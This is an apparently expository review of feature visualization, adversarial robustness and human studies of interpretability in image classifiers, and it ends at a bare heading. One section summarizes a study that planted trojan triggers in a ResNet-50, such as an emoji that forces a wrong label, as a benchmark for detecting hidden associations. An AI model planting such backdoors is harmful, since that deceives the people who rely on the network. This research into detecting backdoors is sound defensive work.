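Santurkar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 this way and used it to generate images. They drew a blurry starting image from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of the target class, then took 60 gradient steps to raise the probability of that class. They used no penalty, transformation or generator. Randomly chosen results were varied and recognisable, although the network classified only about 45% of photographs correctly.

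These images did better than those of BigGAN, a leading generator of the time, on one automatic measure of quality and worse on another. Their Inception Score, which is higher when a separate classifier labels the images confidently and gives them varied labels, was 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN and 331.9 for real photographs. Their FID, where lower is better, was 36.0, compared with 7.4 for BigGAN. Santurkar and colleagues suspected that the Inception Score overrated their images, because images optimized for one classifier tend to make others confident too.

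The starting point was also a weak prior, because it supplied the class's typical colours and a rough layout. The search could move only a distance of 40 from it, an average of about 0.1 per pixel value, so much of the colour in the final images may come from the starting point.

In a cleaner test, *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) maximized single units in the layer before the logits, starting from random photographs or from noise. The limit of 1,000 on distance from the starting image had no effect, since no two images of this size are more than 388 apart. The paper compared ordinary and robust networks on ImageNet and on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of ImageNet's photographs into nine broad groups such as dogs, frogs and insects. The table gives each network's accuracy on unaltered test photographs and on photographs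 with the most damaging changes the researchers could find within ε = 3.

| Network | Restricted ImageNet | Restricted, altered | ImageNet | ImageNet, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG16 | 98.22% | 2.17% | 73.36% | 0.35% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 98.01% | 4.74% | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 92.39% | 81.91% | 57.90% | 35.16% |

In the robust network, maximizing any given unit produced the same recognisable feature from every starting image, and the test photographs that activated the unit most also contained that feature. In the ordinary ResNet-50, the search easily raised the activation, but the result looked like the starting image or an abstract pattern. Adding jitter and rotation to the search on an ordinary VGG16 gave better pictures than plain ascent, but they were still harder to interpret than the robust network's. Engstrom and colleagues judged the images by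 eye.

The two ResNet-50s have the same layers and strides, so the uneven gradients that strides and pooling produce cannot be the main reason for the noise. The noise must come largely from what training did to the weights.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Engstrom and colleagues altered one photograph to make its activations in the layer before the logits match those of another. With the ordinary network, the altered photograph still looked like the original even when the activations nearly matched. With the robust network, it resembled the other photograph, and no small alteration could produce a close match. This held even when the target photograph came from a class absent from the network's training data.

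A recognisable picture may still reveal that a classifier learned the wrong thing. Santurkar and colleagues trained a classifier only to tell horses from zebras, and made it robust to limited changes in each pixel value. The classifier seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky. Raising the "horse" score of a zebra photograph failed to give a plausible horse, and there was no image prior to supply one.

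### Patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people

If an ordinary network's unconstrained images look like noise, the reason may be that the network relies on patterns that look like noise to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue for this explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an adversary makes the worst allowed change to each image. A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust.

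An invented example shows how the two kinds differ. Suppose an image consists of two measurements, A and B. A averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. B averages +0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A alone gives the right class 84% of the time, and B alone 98%. Now suppose an adversary can change either measurement by up to 0.3. For the first class, this can lower A's average to 0.7, which is still on the correct side of zero, but it can lower B's to −0.1, which is on the wrong side. So B is the better predictor but is not robust, and a person who notices only large changes would not see it.

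The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives 1/1 = 1 for A and 0.2/0.01 = 20 for B. These weights are also the gradient, so plain gradient ascent would change B twenty times as fast as A. The result would accurately show what the classifier uses, but a person would see mostly meaningless detail.

To test whether such patterns exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that look mislabelled. For each photograph, they chose a target class at random, made a small change that caused an ordinary classifier to assign that class, and gave the photograph the target label. A picture of a dog might therefore be labelled "ship". They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. In a second version, the target depended on the original class, so that, for example,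 every dog was labelled "ship". A network that learned the visible objects from this set would do badly on the test.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, labels fixed by original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. The new networks could only have learned to recognise real dogs from the small changes, so those changes must carry information about dogs that holds for new photographs. Gabriel Goh found that a little of the accuracy in the random version could come from visible features that the changes had slightly strengthened. That cannot explain the accuracy in the second version, where the visible features pointed to the wrong class.

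Ilyas and colleagues concluded that image priors hide features that matter to an ordinary network. They argued that as long as a network relies on such features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

The experiment used small changes to photographs, while a fooling image made from static is much farther from any photograph. The experiment shows that ordinary networks use some patterns invisible to people, but it cannot show that all the static in a fooling image consists of such patterns, and there is evidence that it doesn't. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial changes that do not carry over to other networks, and a network trained on them did not learn to classify well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, meaning flaws specific to one set of weights.

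*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises a different objection to the argument. If non-robust features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone, and the paper disputes that it can. A classifier may still use these features even if the paper is right, so the objection is about how much they have to do with the content of photographs.

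### Noise as interference between features

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explain the noise differently. A layer can represent more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions, called superposition. This works because few features are present in any one image, so the overlaps seldom add up, but an adversary can make them do so. If a target feature overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each, activating each of those by 0.2 raises the target's apparent activation by 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, with none of the 50 clearly present. The resulting image looks like noise because it mixes traces of many unrelated features.

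Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not measure superposition directly in ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations, and these reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. This evidence is indirect, and they could not change superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness would change.

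On this account, the static still results from what the network learned, but it is a poor picture of the chosen unit because it mainly shows the unit's neighbours. The two accounts may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarially trained toy networks drop some features altogether, and that these are the non-robust features Ilyas and colleagues defined. Researchers have yet to confirm this in full-sized networks.

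### The prior moves into the training

Engstrom and colleagues describe robustness as a prior on the features a network can learn, although robust classifiers seem to produce recognisable pictures with no prior, which feature visualization had lacked. The experimenter chooses a set of changes that people ignore, and training forces the network to ignore them too.

Ilyas and colleagues worked out the effect exactly for classes that follow bell curves, as in the example of A and B. If Σ is the true covariance matrix of the measurements, adversarial training with a small enough ε learns

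Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)·I + √((1/λ)·Σ + ¼Σ²)

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ grows with the allowed change. In effect, the classifier treats every measurement as noisier than it is, and the adjustment matters most for measurements that vary little. With 1/λ = 0.25, the variance of A rises from 1 to 1.46 and that of B from 0.01 to 0.31. The weights become 1/1.46 ≈ 0.69 and 0.2/0.31 ≈ 0.66, so gradient ascent now changes A and B about equally fast. Accuracy falls from 98.7% to 88%. Under the worst change of size 0.3, it rises from 33% to 78%. The ImageNet networks show the same pattern.

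The prior has therefore moved into the network. If plain gradient ascent on a robust classifier puts grass under a lawn mower, the grass must come from the classifier's own gradient, because there is no generator to add it. The drawback is that the image shows what the robust network relies on. It is not evidence that an ordinary ResNet-50, which correctly classifies about 18 percentage points more of ImageNet's test photographs, relies on the same things.

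Ordinary networks also yield recognisable images under weak priors, such as the flags that Direct Ascent Synthesis drew from CLIP, so ordinary training must store visible shapes too. In the example, a prior that forbids changes to B produces a picture of A. The ordinary classifier does use A, but with a weight of 1 compared with 20 for B, so the picture is accurate but badly incomplete. Nobody knows the corresponding ratio for real networks.

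*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) builds a weak prior of this kind into the network. Its classifier receives the image at several resolutions at once and combines predictions from several layers. The paper proposes that a network will be robust if the changes that fool it look meaningful to people.

### Why some gradients look like objects

The gradients of robust classifiers highlight things people notice, a property known as perceptually aligned gradients. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) showed that adversarial training is not necessary for it. They used randomized smoothing, which replaces a classifier f with its average over noisy copies of the image:

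f_σ(x) = E[f(x + n)], where n is random noise with standard deviation σ

One experiment used an ImageNet ResNet-50 that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had trained on photographs with added noise. The search changed an image over 300 steps to raise the logit of a target class, averaged over 20 noisy copies of the image at each step. The resulting images resembled the target class, while the same search on an ordinary network produced grainy noise. However, the images from the noise-trained network often lacked overall coherence, and one image of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes. When the noise had a standard deviation of σ = 0.25, the search scattered features over the image, and with σ = 1 it tended to draw a single object.

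The result supports a general link between robustness and recognisable images. But Kaur and colleagues also averaged the gradient over noisy copies, which is a form of transformation robustness with added noise as the transformation. They did not test this averaging on an ordinary network, so their images don't show how much of the improvement came from training the network on noisy photographs.

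Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation in terms of the data manifold, the thin surface within the space of all images on which photographs lie. At any photograph, some directions run along this surface and lead to other plausible photographs, and the rest lead off it. Split the gradient g into a part g_on along the surface and a part g_off pointing away from it. If n is a small random change with variance σ² in every direction, the network's output changes by about g·n, so

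average squared change from the off-surface part of n ≈ σ²‖g_off‖²

average squared change from all of n ≈ σ²‖g‖²

The ratio of the two is ‖g_off‖²/‖g‖². If a network ignores off-surface changes, its gradient lies almost entirely along the surface, and following the gradient turns the image into something more like another photograph.

Robust training treats directions along the surface and off it alike, but the network must stay sensitive along the surface to tell classes apart, while it can become insensitive off the surface without classifying any worse. Srinivas and colleagues tested this explanation on ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with several methods and strengths of robust training. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder and compared each network's gradient with that of a diffusion model. As they strengthened the training, the networks first became insensitive to off-surface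 changes while their on-surface sensitivity hardly changed, and their gradients came to resemble those of the diffusion model. With still stronger training, on-surface sensitivity, accuracy and this resemblance all fell. The explanation remains partly a hypothesis, because they did not prove that robust training has this effect on deep networks.

This account favours the view that an unconstrained search leaves the range where training applies. It seems to conflict with Ilyas and colleagues, who treat the faint patterns as real properties of photographs, which would put them on the surface. The measurement cannot settle the matter, because an autoencoder keeps the main ways in which photographs vary and would probably discard a faint pattern like B. The pattern would then count as off the surface even though it predicts the label.

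Gradients can also contain parts that have nothing to do with classification. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites Srinivas and Fleuret's 2021 result that one can alter an ordinary classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)), so no probability changes, but every logit's gradient changes by ∂g/∂x. A search that maximizes a logit could therefore follow g and reveal nothing about how the network classifies.

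Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, found that training classifiers directly to have aligned gradients made them significantly more robust.

### How far robustness goes

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, ran activation maximization without an image prior on 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers. They started from uniform random noise, followed the gradient of the class's log probability, and stopped once the class probability reached 90%. Only the most robust networks produced recognisable images, and only for some classes. The table shows four of the networks.

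| Accuracy on altered photographs | Classes with recognisable images |
|---|---|
| 0% | none |
| 43.21% | none |
| 60.04% | dog, horse |
| 71.07% | horse, dog, deer |

An ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 and an ordinary CLIP model also produced noise, while robust ImageNet networks produced textures and parts of objects. These results are more modest than those of Santurkar and colleagues, whose search began from class-specific colours and layouts, which probably contributed to their images. The two teams also used networks trained to resist different kinds of change.

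Salvatore and colleagues also estimated how many independent directions the images for one class vary in, using the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the main directions of variation. The ratio equals k when the variation is spread evenly over k directions. It was about 10 for photographs of a CIFAR-10 class, about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the images found for an ordinary network, and about 250 for the most robust networks. The few recognisable images came from classes with low values, such as deer, at 80.

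Part of the first figure is due to the search procedure. An ordinary network reaches 90% after a tiny change to the image, so the search stops close to its random start, and the images vary in nearly every direction because the starting noise does. Salvatore and colleagues found that the distance the search travels shrinks towards zero as the participation ratio rises. This kind of static is therefore mostly the starting image, and is weak evidence of which patterns the ordinary network prefers. But the network does classify almost any static as a horse after a slight adjustment, as we would expect if the region it labels "horse" were far too large.

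Even a robust classifier that gives recognisable pictures may place the boundaries between classes differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four robust ImageNet classifiers and searched for images that two of them confidently assigned to different classes. Earlier searches over pixels had often given unrecognisable images when both classifiers were robust, so they ran the search through BigGAN. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for a total of 1,008 images.

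Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers had to average about 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers compared on each image can agree with a given person. The experiment still shows that people agreed with one another about these images and that none of the four classifiers matched them clearly more often than the rest. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the images. These matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while one person matched another 81.3% of the time.

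## Tests of whether the images help people predict a network

Most of the evidence so far relies on researchers' judgments of how the images look or on automatic scores. A stricter test is whether the images help people predict what the network will do. If an image shows what a channel responds to, someone who has studied it should be able to tell which new photographs will activate that channel. Since 2020, several groups have run such tests, usually comparing synthetic images with photographs that strongly activate the channel.

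### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested channels in the middle layers of GoogLeNet. For each channel, a participant saw nine reference images that raise its average activation as far as possible and nine that lower it as far as possible. Between the two sets were two new photographs, one from near the top and one from near the bottom of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, ranked by how strongly they activate the channel. The participant chose the one they thought would activate the channel strongly, then learned whether they were right.

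The reference images were either synthetic, made with the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues, or real photographs, and a third condition had none. The first experiment covered 45 channels and had ten participants who knew convolutional networks. They chose correctly 82 ± 4% of the time with synthetic images and 92 ± 2% with photographs (± two standard errors; chance is 50%). Without reference images, they did little better than chance. When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images, and more often very confident.

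Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline, and the result surprised them. They ran a second experiment with 23 people, 13 of whom had no expertise, and varied the number of reference images. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues later repeated the original comparison online with 130 people for each kind of reference image, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021).

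| Experiment | Reference images | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 10 people | nine strongest and nine weakest | 82% | 92% |
| Second, 23 people | nine strongest and nine weakest | 72% | 91% |
| Second, 23 people | one strongest | about 65% | 73% |
| Online, 260 people | nine strongest and nine weakest | 65% | 84% |

Photographs helped people more every time. This advantage held in most layers and for both experts and lay people, and it did not depend on which channels the researchers picked. Nine of the 45 channels in the first experiment were ones that Olah and colleagues or the researchers had singled out as easy to interpret. People did slightly better on these, but photographs still helped them more.

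Results varied widely between channels. For one channel, four of the ten participants chose correctly with synthetic images and nine did with photographs. For another, the numbers were reversed. Borowski and colleagues had expected synthetic images to work best in the early layers, where channels respond to simple patterns, but found no such trend. One early channel seemed to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes, which was clear from the photographs but surprisingly unclear from the synthetic images.

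One objection is that the test favours photographs as explanations, since people also have to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that explanations are mostly meant to show how a network behaves on natural inputs. They added that supporters of feature visualization see its independence from natural images as an advantage, because it is supposed to isolate what a channel detects. If it did, people should be able to apply what they learned to photographs.

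The reply is fair, but the test still measures only how well people predict the network. If a channel detects feathers, someone who has seen nine photographs of birds can believe that it detects beaks and still correctly pick the new photograph with a bird in it.

The synthetic images also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the search as soon as the activation matched that of the photographs, the resulting images had much less colour contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. The method therefore produces readable images only at activations far above those that photographs reach, but people had to make predictions about photographs.

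### Covering part of an image

Supporters of synthetic images argue that photographs show a cause together with whatever usually accompanies it, such as a dog's eyes with its face, whereas a synthetic image contains, in principle, only what raises the activation. Zimmermann and colleagues designed their 2021 study to test this claim. They reasoned that people who know the cause should be able to predict how the activation changes when part of it disappears.

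Researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a square of uniform colour covering part of it. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. The main experiment had 250 online participants, 50 for each of five kinds of reference image, and covered 18 channels from nine layers.

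Participants who saw no reference images were right 60 ± 3% of the time. Accuracy was about 67% with synthetic images and 66% to 67% with photographs, with a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images, and with photographs blurred outside the region that mattered most to the channel. Only the condition without reference images differed significantly from the others. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants.

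Without any reference images, people chose correctly 60% of the time by looking at the photograph alone. Always choosing the copy in which the square hides less of the main object would have been right about 63% of the time, as would always choosing the copy in which the square covers the more uniform region, such as blue sky. With all the reference images together, people did only about seven points better than with none, and about four points better than these rules.

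This is evidence against the claim that synthetic images isolate causes in a way people can use. It is weaker evidence that they are no better than photographs, because the test may have been too coarse to detect a difference. The square was 90 pixels wide and covered about 16% of the image, so it could often hide a dog's eyes and much of its face together. Some pairs of copies also differed little in activation, and people did worse on those. The results with blurred photographs suggest the same, since these showed people where to look but still did not help more than ordinary photographs.

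Participants agreed with one another only moderately, and those who saw synthetic images were relatively inconsistent. Zimmermann and colleagues suggested that people are more used to photographs and so draw more similar conclusions from them.

### Nine networks and harder photographs

Both studies used one network from 2014. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, again asked people to choose between two photographs, but tested nine networks. These ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and included two networks trained on 400 million captioned images. The released data cover 767 units, mostly whole channels, and more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

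The 2017 recipe needed adjusting for each network because settings tuned for GoogLeNet worked badly on others. For every unit, Zimmermann and colleagues looked for the strongest diversity term that still produced images that activated the unit at least as much as the best photograph. They made no synthetic images for the two vision transformers because the usual method gave incoherent pictures, and a published alternative added so much random noise that it amounted to trying images at random.

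With photographs, people answered about 80% of questions correctly on all nine networks, and they did better than with synthetic images on all seven networks that had both. Neither larger networks nor more training data made units easier to understand. With synthetic images, people may have done worse on the more accurate networks.

One of the seven networks was a robust ResNet-50, which is relevant to the argument that robust training makes unconstrained search give recognisable pictures. Synthetic images helped people significantly more with this network than with an ordinary ResNet-50, and more than with any other network except GoogLeNet. Training can therefore make feature visualizations more useful as well as better looking. Photographs for the same units still helped far more.

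Zimmermann and colleagues then made the choice harder in tests of an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on captioned images, by taking the two photographs from less extreme points in the ranking. In the mildest version, the strongly activating photograph still activated the unit more than 99% of ImageNet images did. Accuracy with photographs as references dropped sharply, and accuracy with synthetic images fell close to 50%.

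About 13,000 of ImageNet's training photographs activate any given unit above its 99th percentile. If a synthetic image barely helps people predict the unit's response to a photograph at that threshold, then what they learned from the image applied to only a small part of even the strong responses.

The harder test would be unfair if a unit detected one thing at its peak and something else at slightly lower activations. Zimmermann and colleagues found that activations tailed off smoothly, with no separate bump at the top. That makes a sudden change of behaviour unlikely but doesn't exclude a gradual one, since a unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars could also have a smooth tail.

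### A shortcut in the design

Some participants in the 2020 study mentioned that when one photograph clearly resembled the reference images that activated the channel least, they could rule it out and choose the other. This strategy did not require understanding the channel.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this strategy helps. They repeated the choice task on two of the nine networks, with photographs as references. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, around number 25,000 of 50,000, which give almost no information about what activates the unit. If the task measured only whether people understood the unit, participants should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 (2,480 trials, 62 people) and 53.6% on the vision transformer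 ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials, 46 people), both significantly above chance.

The raw scores from the older design are therefore too high, by a different amount for each network. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtracted the new baselines, which left about 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32. By this measure, the vision transformer is easier to understand than ResNet-50.

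The reversal depends on subtraction being the right correction. Suppose instead that people understand the unit in a share k of trials and always get those right, and that in the rest they do as well as in the control, with accuracy b. The score is then

s = k + (1 − k) · b, so k = (s − b)/(1 − b)

This gives (0.83 − 0.60)/0.40 ≈ 57% for ResNet-50 and (0.80 − 0.536)/0.464 ≈ 57% for ViT-B/32. With b = 0.5 for both, the shares would have been 66% and 60%. The correction removes the gap between the networks, so the old ranking of the two is not reliable.

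The shortcut may also explain part of the advantage of photographs over synthetic images. Nobody has run the control with synthetic references, so the size of the shortcut there is unknown. It could well be smaller, since a weakly activating photograph should be easier to recognise from other photographs than from synthetic patterns. In some trials of their second experiment, Borowski and colleagues showed only one strongly activating reference and no weak ones, so people could not use weak references to rule a photograph out. Photographs still led by 73% to about 65%, so the shortcut does not fully explain their advantage. It may have widened the lead, though, which was 19 points with nine strong and nine weak references.

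### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two tasks that people can't solve by elimination. In one, people click on the part of a new photograph where they expect a feature to be active. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. The features come from sparse autoencoders, so each should represent a single concept. The networks are six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled photographs, and the other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) are general-purpose models trained without such labels. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

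For the clicks, Colin and colleagues compute a heatmap of how much each part of the photograph matters to the feature. They find the share p of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and the share p_μ with a lower value than the average. The score is

s = 0.5 · p/p_μ if p is below p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ) otherwise

If 80% of the pixels are below average, a click at the 90th percentile scores 0.75 and one at the 40th scores 0.25. A score of 0.5 means the click landed on a point of average value, although Colin and colleagues treat it as chance. In this example, a random click would score 0.35 on average. The more a feature concentrates in one spot, the lower random clicks score, so the new scale's baseline also shifts a little.

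The median click score was 86 out of 100 for ViT-B/16, the larger of the two networks trained on labels. It was 79.7 for CLIP, 79.6 for DINOv3, 71.4 for SigLIP and 71 for DINOv2. People also agreed more on how to describe ViT-B/16's features than those of the four general-purpose models, and their descriptions matched the photographs better. Features that were active in a small, well-defined area were easier to locate and describe. The comparison covers only six networks, so this pattern could have other causes.

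People were most confident about DINOv2, although they were worst at locating its features. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to how well people understand a network, which is a reason to distrust judgements of how clear a feature visualization looks.

Colin and colleagues showed each participant a synthetic MACO image, which has the frequency spectrum of an average photograph, together with nine highly activating photographs and their heatmaps. The scores measure what people learned from all of these at once, so they do not show whether the synthetic images helped. Running the same tasks without the MACO image would show what it adds, but Colin and colleagues did not report this comparison.

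### Cause and co-occurrence in vision transformers

Even if photographs help people predict a network, they may still mislead them about what causes its activity. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found direct evidence of this in a CLIP vision transformer. People usually label a feature by finding the photographs that activate it most and looking at the patches where it is most active. But the layers of a vision transformer exchange information between patches, so a feature may be active at one patch because of something elsewhere in the image.

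A feature they call "Despair" was most active on a patch of bare floor. Tracing the activation back to the input showed that it came from spilled pills elsewhere in the photograph, and the feature was active only when the pills appeared with a frowning face. Another feature seemed to detect open mouths, but it also required eyes and a nose.

Han and colleagues checked their tracing method by adding patches of the photograph to a blank image one at a time. Adding patches in the order given by the tracing restored the feature's activation much faster than adding the most active patches first. They also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and counted those whose most active patches did not match the cause of the activation. Such features were rare before the ninth layer and made up about 14% in layer 22. The counts rely on the researchers' judgement and come from a single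 model.

For a minority of features in late layers, looking at the brightest spot in a photograph gives the wrong answer. This supports the argument for synthesis insofar as it shows that co-occurrence is a real problem, but Han and colleagues made no synthetic images, so they did not test whether synthesis solves it. A synthetic image for "Despair" might well contain both pills and a face, but a viewer could not tell from it whether the feature needs both or responds to either. Removing one and measuring again would settle the question, and this works equally well on a photograph.

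Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, similarly treat highly activating photographs as a source of guesses that then have to be tested. For example, one CLIP feature was active on photographs of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag, as one would expect if it stood for Brazil. The closest feature in DINOv2 also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps, so the guess that it stood for Brazil failed.

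Stevens and colleagues also change a feature's value inside the network and observe what happens to the output. Lowering a feature that represents a bird's markings changes the species the network predicts, and suppressing a "sand" or "grass" feature removes that label from a scene while leaving the others in place. They criticize feature visualization for offering no such check. But a guess taken from a synthetic image can be tested the same way, so the criticism applies to anyone who interprets a feature from images alone, whether synthetic or photographs. Changing a feature shows how the rest of the network uses it, but not what in the image made it active, which Han and colleagues traced.

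### Networks with a planted trigger

In all these experiments, nobody knew for certain what a unit detects. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, avoided this problem by planting known associations, called trojans, in a network. They trained a ResNet-50 for two more epochs (full passes through the ImageNet training set) with a small share of the images altered or mislabelled, so that it learned to give a certain wrong label whenever a certain trigger appeared. The network had twelve trojans, four of each of three kinds.

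| Kind of trigger | Example | Label it causes | Success rate of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small picture pasted into the image | smiley emoji | bullfrog | 92.0–98.0% |
| Style applied to the whole image | elephant skin | ice cream | 82.0–100% |
| Object that occurs in the photograph | fork | cicada | 30.8–42.8% |

Some of the triggers worked only on images of one class. For example, a green star made the network classify a wallet as an orangutan. The network lost 2.9 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary photographs, so a normal test would hardly have revealed the problem.

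Synthesis should have an advantage here. Photographs can reveal a trigger only if the dataset contains it, and an ordinary dataset has no photographs with a smiley emoji pasted into them. A search over all images could still find the trigger.

Casper and colleagues applied nine synthesis methods to the wrong label and kept the ten best images from each. For every trojan, 100 people per method used these images to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Four of the methods were versions of activation maximization. Two maximized the output unit of the wrong label, and two maximized the ten units in the layer before it that contribute most to that label. For each target, one method built the image from Fourier coordinates, as in the 2017 recipe, and the other used a pattern-producing network like those that made the 2014 fooling images.

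The images made with Fourier coordinates gave no convincing sign of success, either for the output unit or for the ten inner units. Maximizing the output unit through a pattern-producing network did much better and was among the four best methods. The other three came from research on adversarial attacks. Two of them use an image generator to produce patches that cause the wrong label when pasted into other photographs. The third searches for real photographs that produce activations inside the network similar to those of such patches, and pastes those in. Maximizing the ten inner units was less useful than maximizing the output unit. Casper and colleagues suggest that several units together usually recognise a trigger, and that many of the inner units respond to unrelated things.

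None of the nine methods led people to the right answer more than half of the time, and none worked for the style triggers. Showing people the images from all nine at once gave the best average, though not by a significant margin. Casper and colleagues attribute this to the methods' different priors, which let one method find what another misses.

The ranking suggests that stronger priors help, since the methods that use a generator or real photographs came out near the top and Fourier coordinates at the bottom. But the methods also differ in other ways. The attack methods search for a patch that works on top of many different photographs, which is close to how the pasted triggers work. Activation maximization instead fills the whole frame, and it may show the class rather than the trigger. The "bullfrog" unit presumably still responds to bullfrogs, so an image of a frog may be accurate and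 still miss the emoji.

The benchmark is easier than real use in some ways, because networks tend to learn planted associations very strongly and the people in the survey had only eight options to choose from. It also has only twelve trojans, and Casper and colleagues are unsure how much failure on it should count against a method. They did not compare synthesized images with highly activating photographs, so the study does not measure the advantage that synthesis should have over them. They also tested 16 tools that highlight the important parts of a given image, using images that already contained the trigger. Most of these tools had trouble doing better than a simple edge detector.

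The benchmark later became the basis of a competition in which entrants tried to help online workers identify the planted triggers. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four of the entries, which introduced new techniques and set a new record on the benchmark. Helping people find the triggers reliably was still difficult.

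## Measurements inside the network

The results of tests with human participants depend on how well people read the images as well as on the images themselves. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) instead compares a network's responses to class visualizations with its responses to photographs. If an image made for the "crocodile" unit shows how the network recognises crocodiles, it should activate roughly the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of crocodiles do.

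### Comparing activations layer by layer

The study visualized only the output units of GoogLeNet (Inception-V1), because each has a known class, such as "crocodile", while nobody knows for certain what a hidden unit detects. It picked ten of the 1,000 classes at random and made ten images for each with the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues. It then compared these images with photographs that the network had classified correctly, across 138 layers and sublayers. Comparing all the photographs in all 1,000 classes would have taken about 1,800 years, so the study used only ten classes and computed only some of the pairs within them.

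For each pair of images and each layer, they computed Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the layer's units by activation for each image and measures how well the two rankings agree. Suppose a photograph gives four units the activations 1, 5, 2 and 9, and a visualization gives them 10, 50, 20 and 90. The order is the same, so the correlation is 1. Multiplying all the activations by ten doesn't lower the correlation, which matters because synthetic images tend to produce far higher activations than photographs do.

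They then rescaled the result:

score = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_vis is the average correlation between visualizations and photographs of the same class, r_same is the average between two photographs of one class, and r_diff is the average between photographs of different classes. With invented values of 0.12, 0.30 and 0.10, the score is 0.02/0.20 = 0.1. The score is 1 when visualizations resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 when they resemble them no more than photographs of other classes do.

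The score stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers, where a photograph of a crocodile was about as similar to a crocodile visualization as to a photograph of a pizza. The score rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

Some of the late rise is unavoidable. The search maximizes an output unit's activation, so the layers just before it must end up in a state that this unit responds to, whatever happened in earlier layers. Geirhos and colleagues add that similar activations in late layers do not show that the network reached them in the same way.

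### How much the low scores mean

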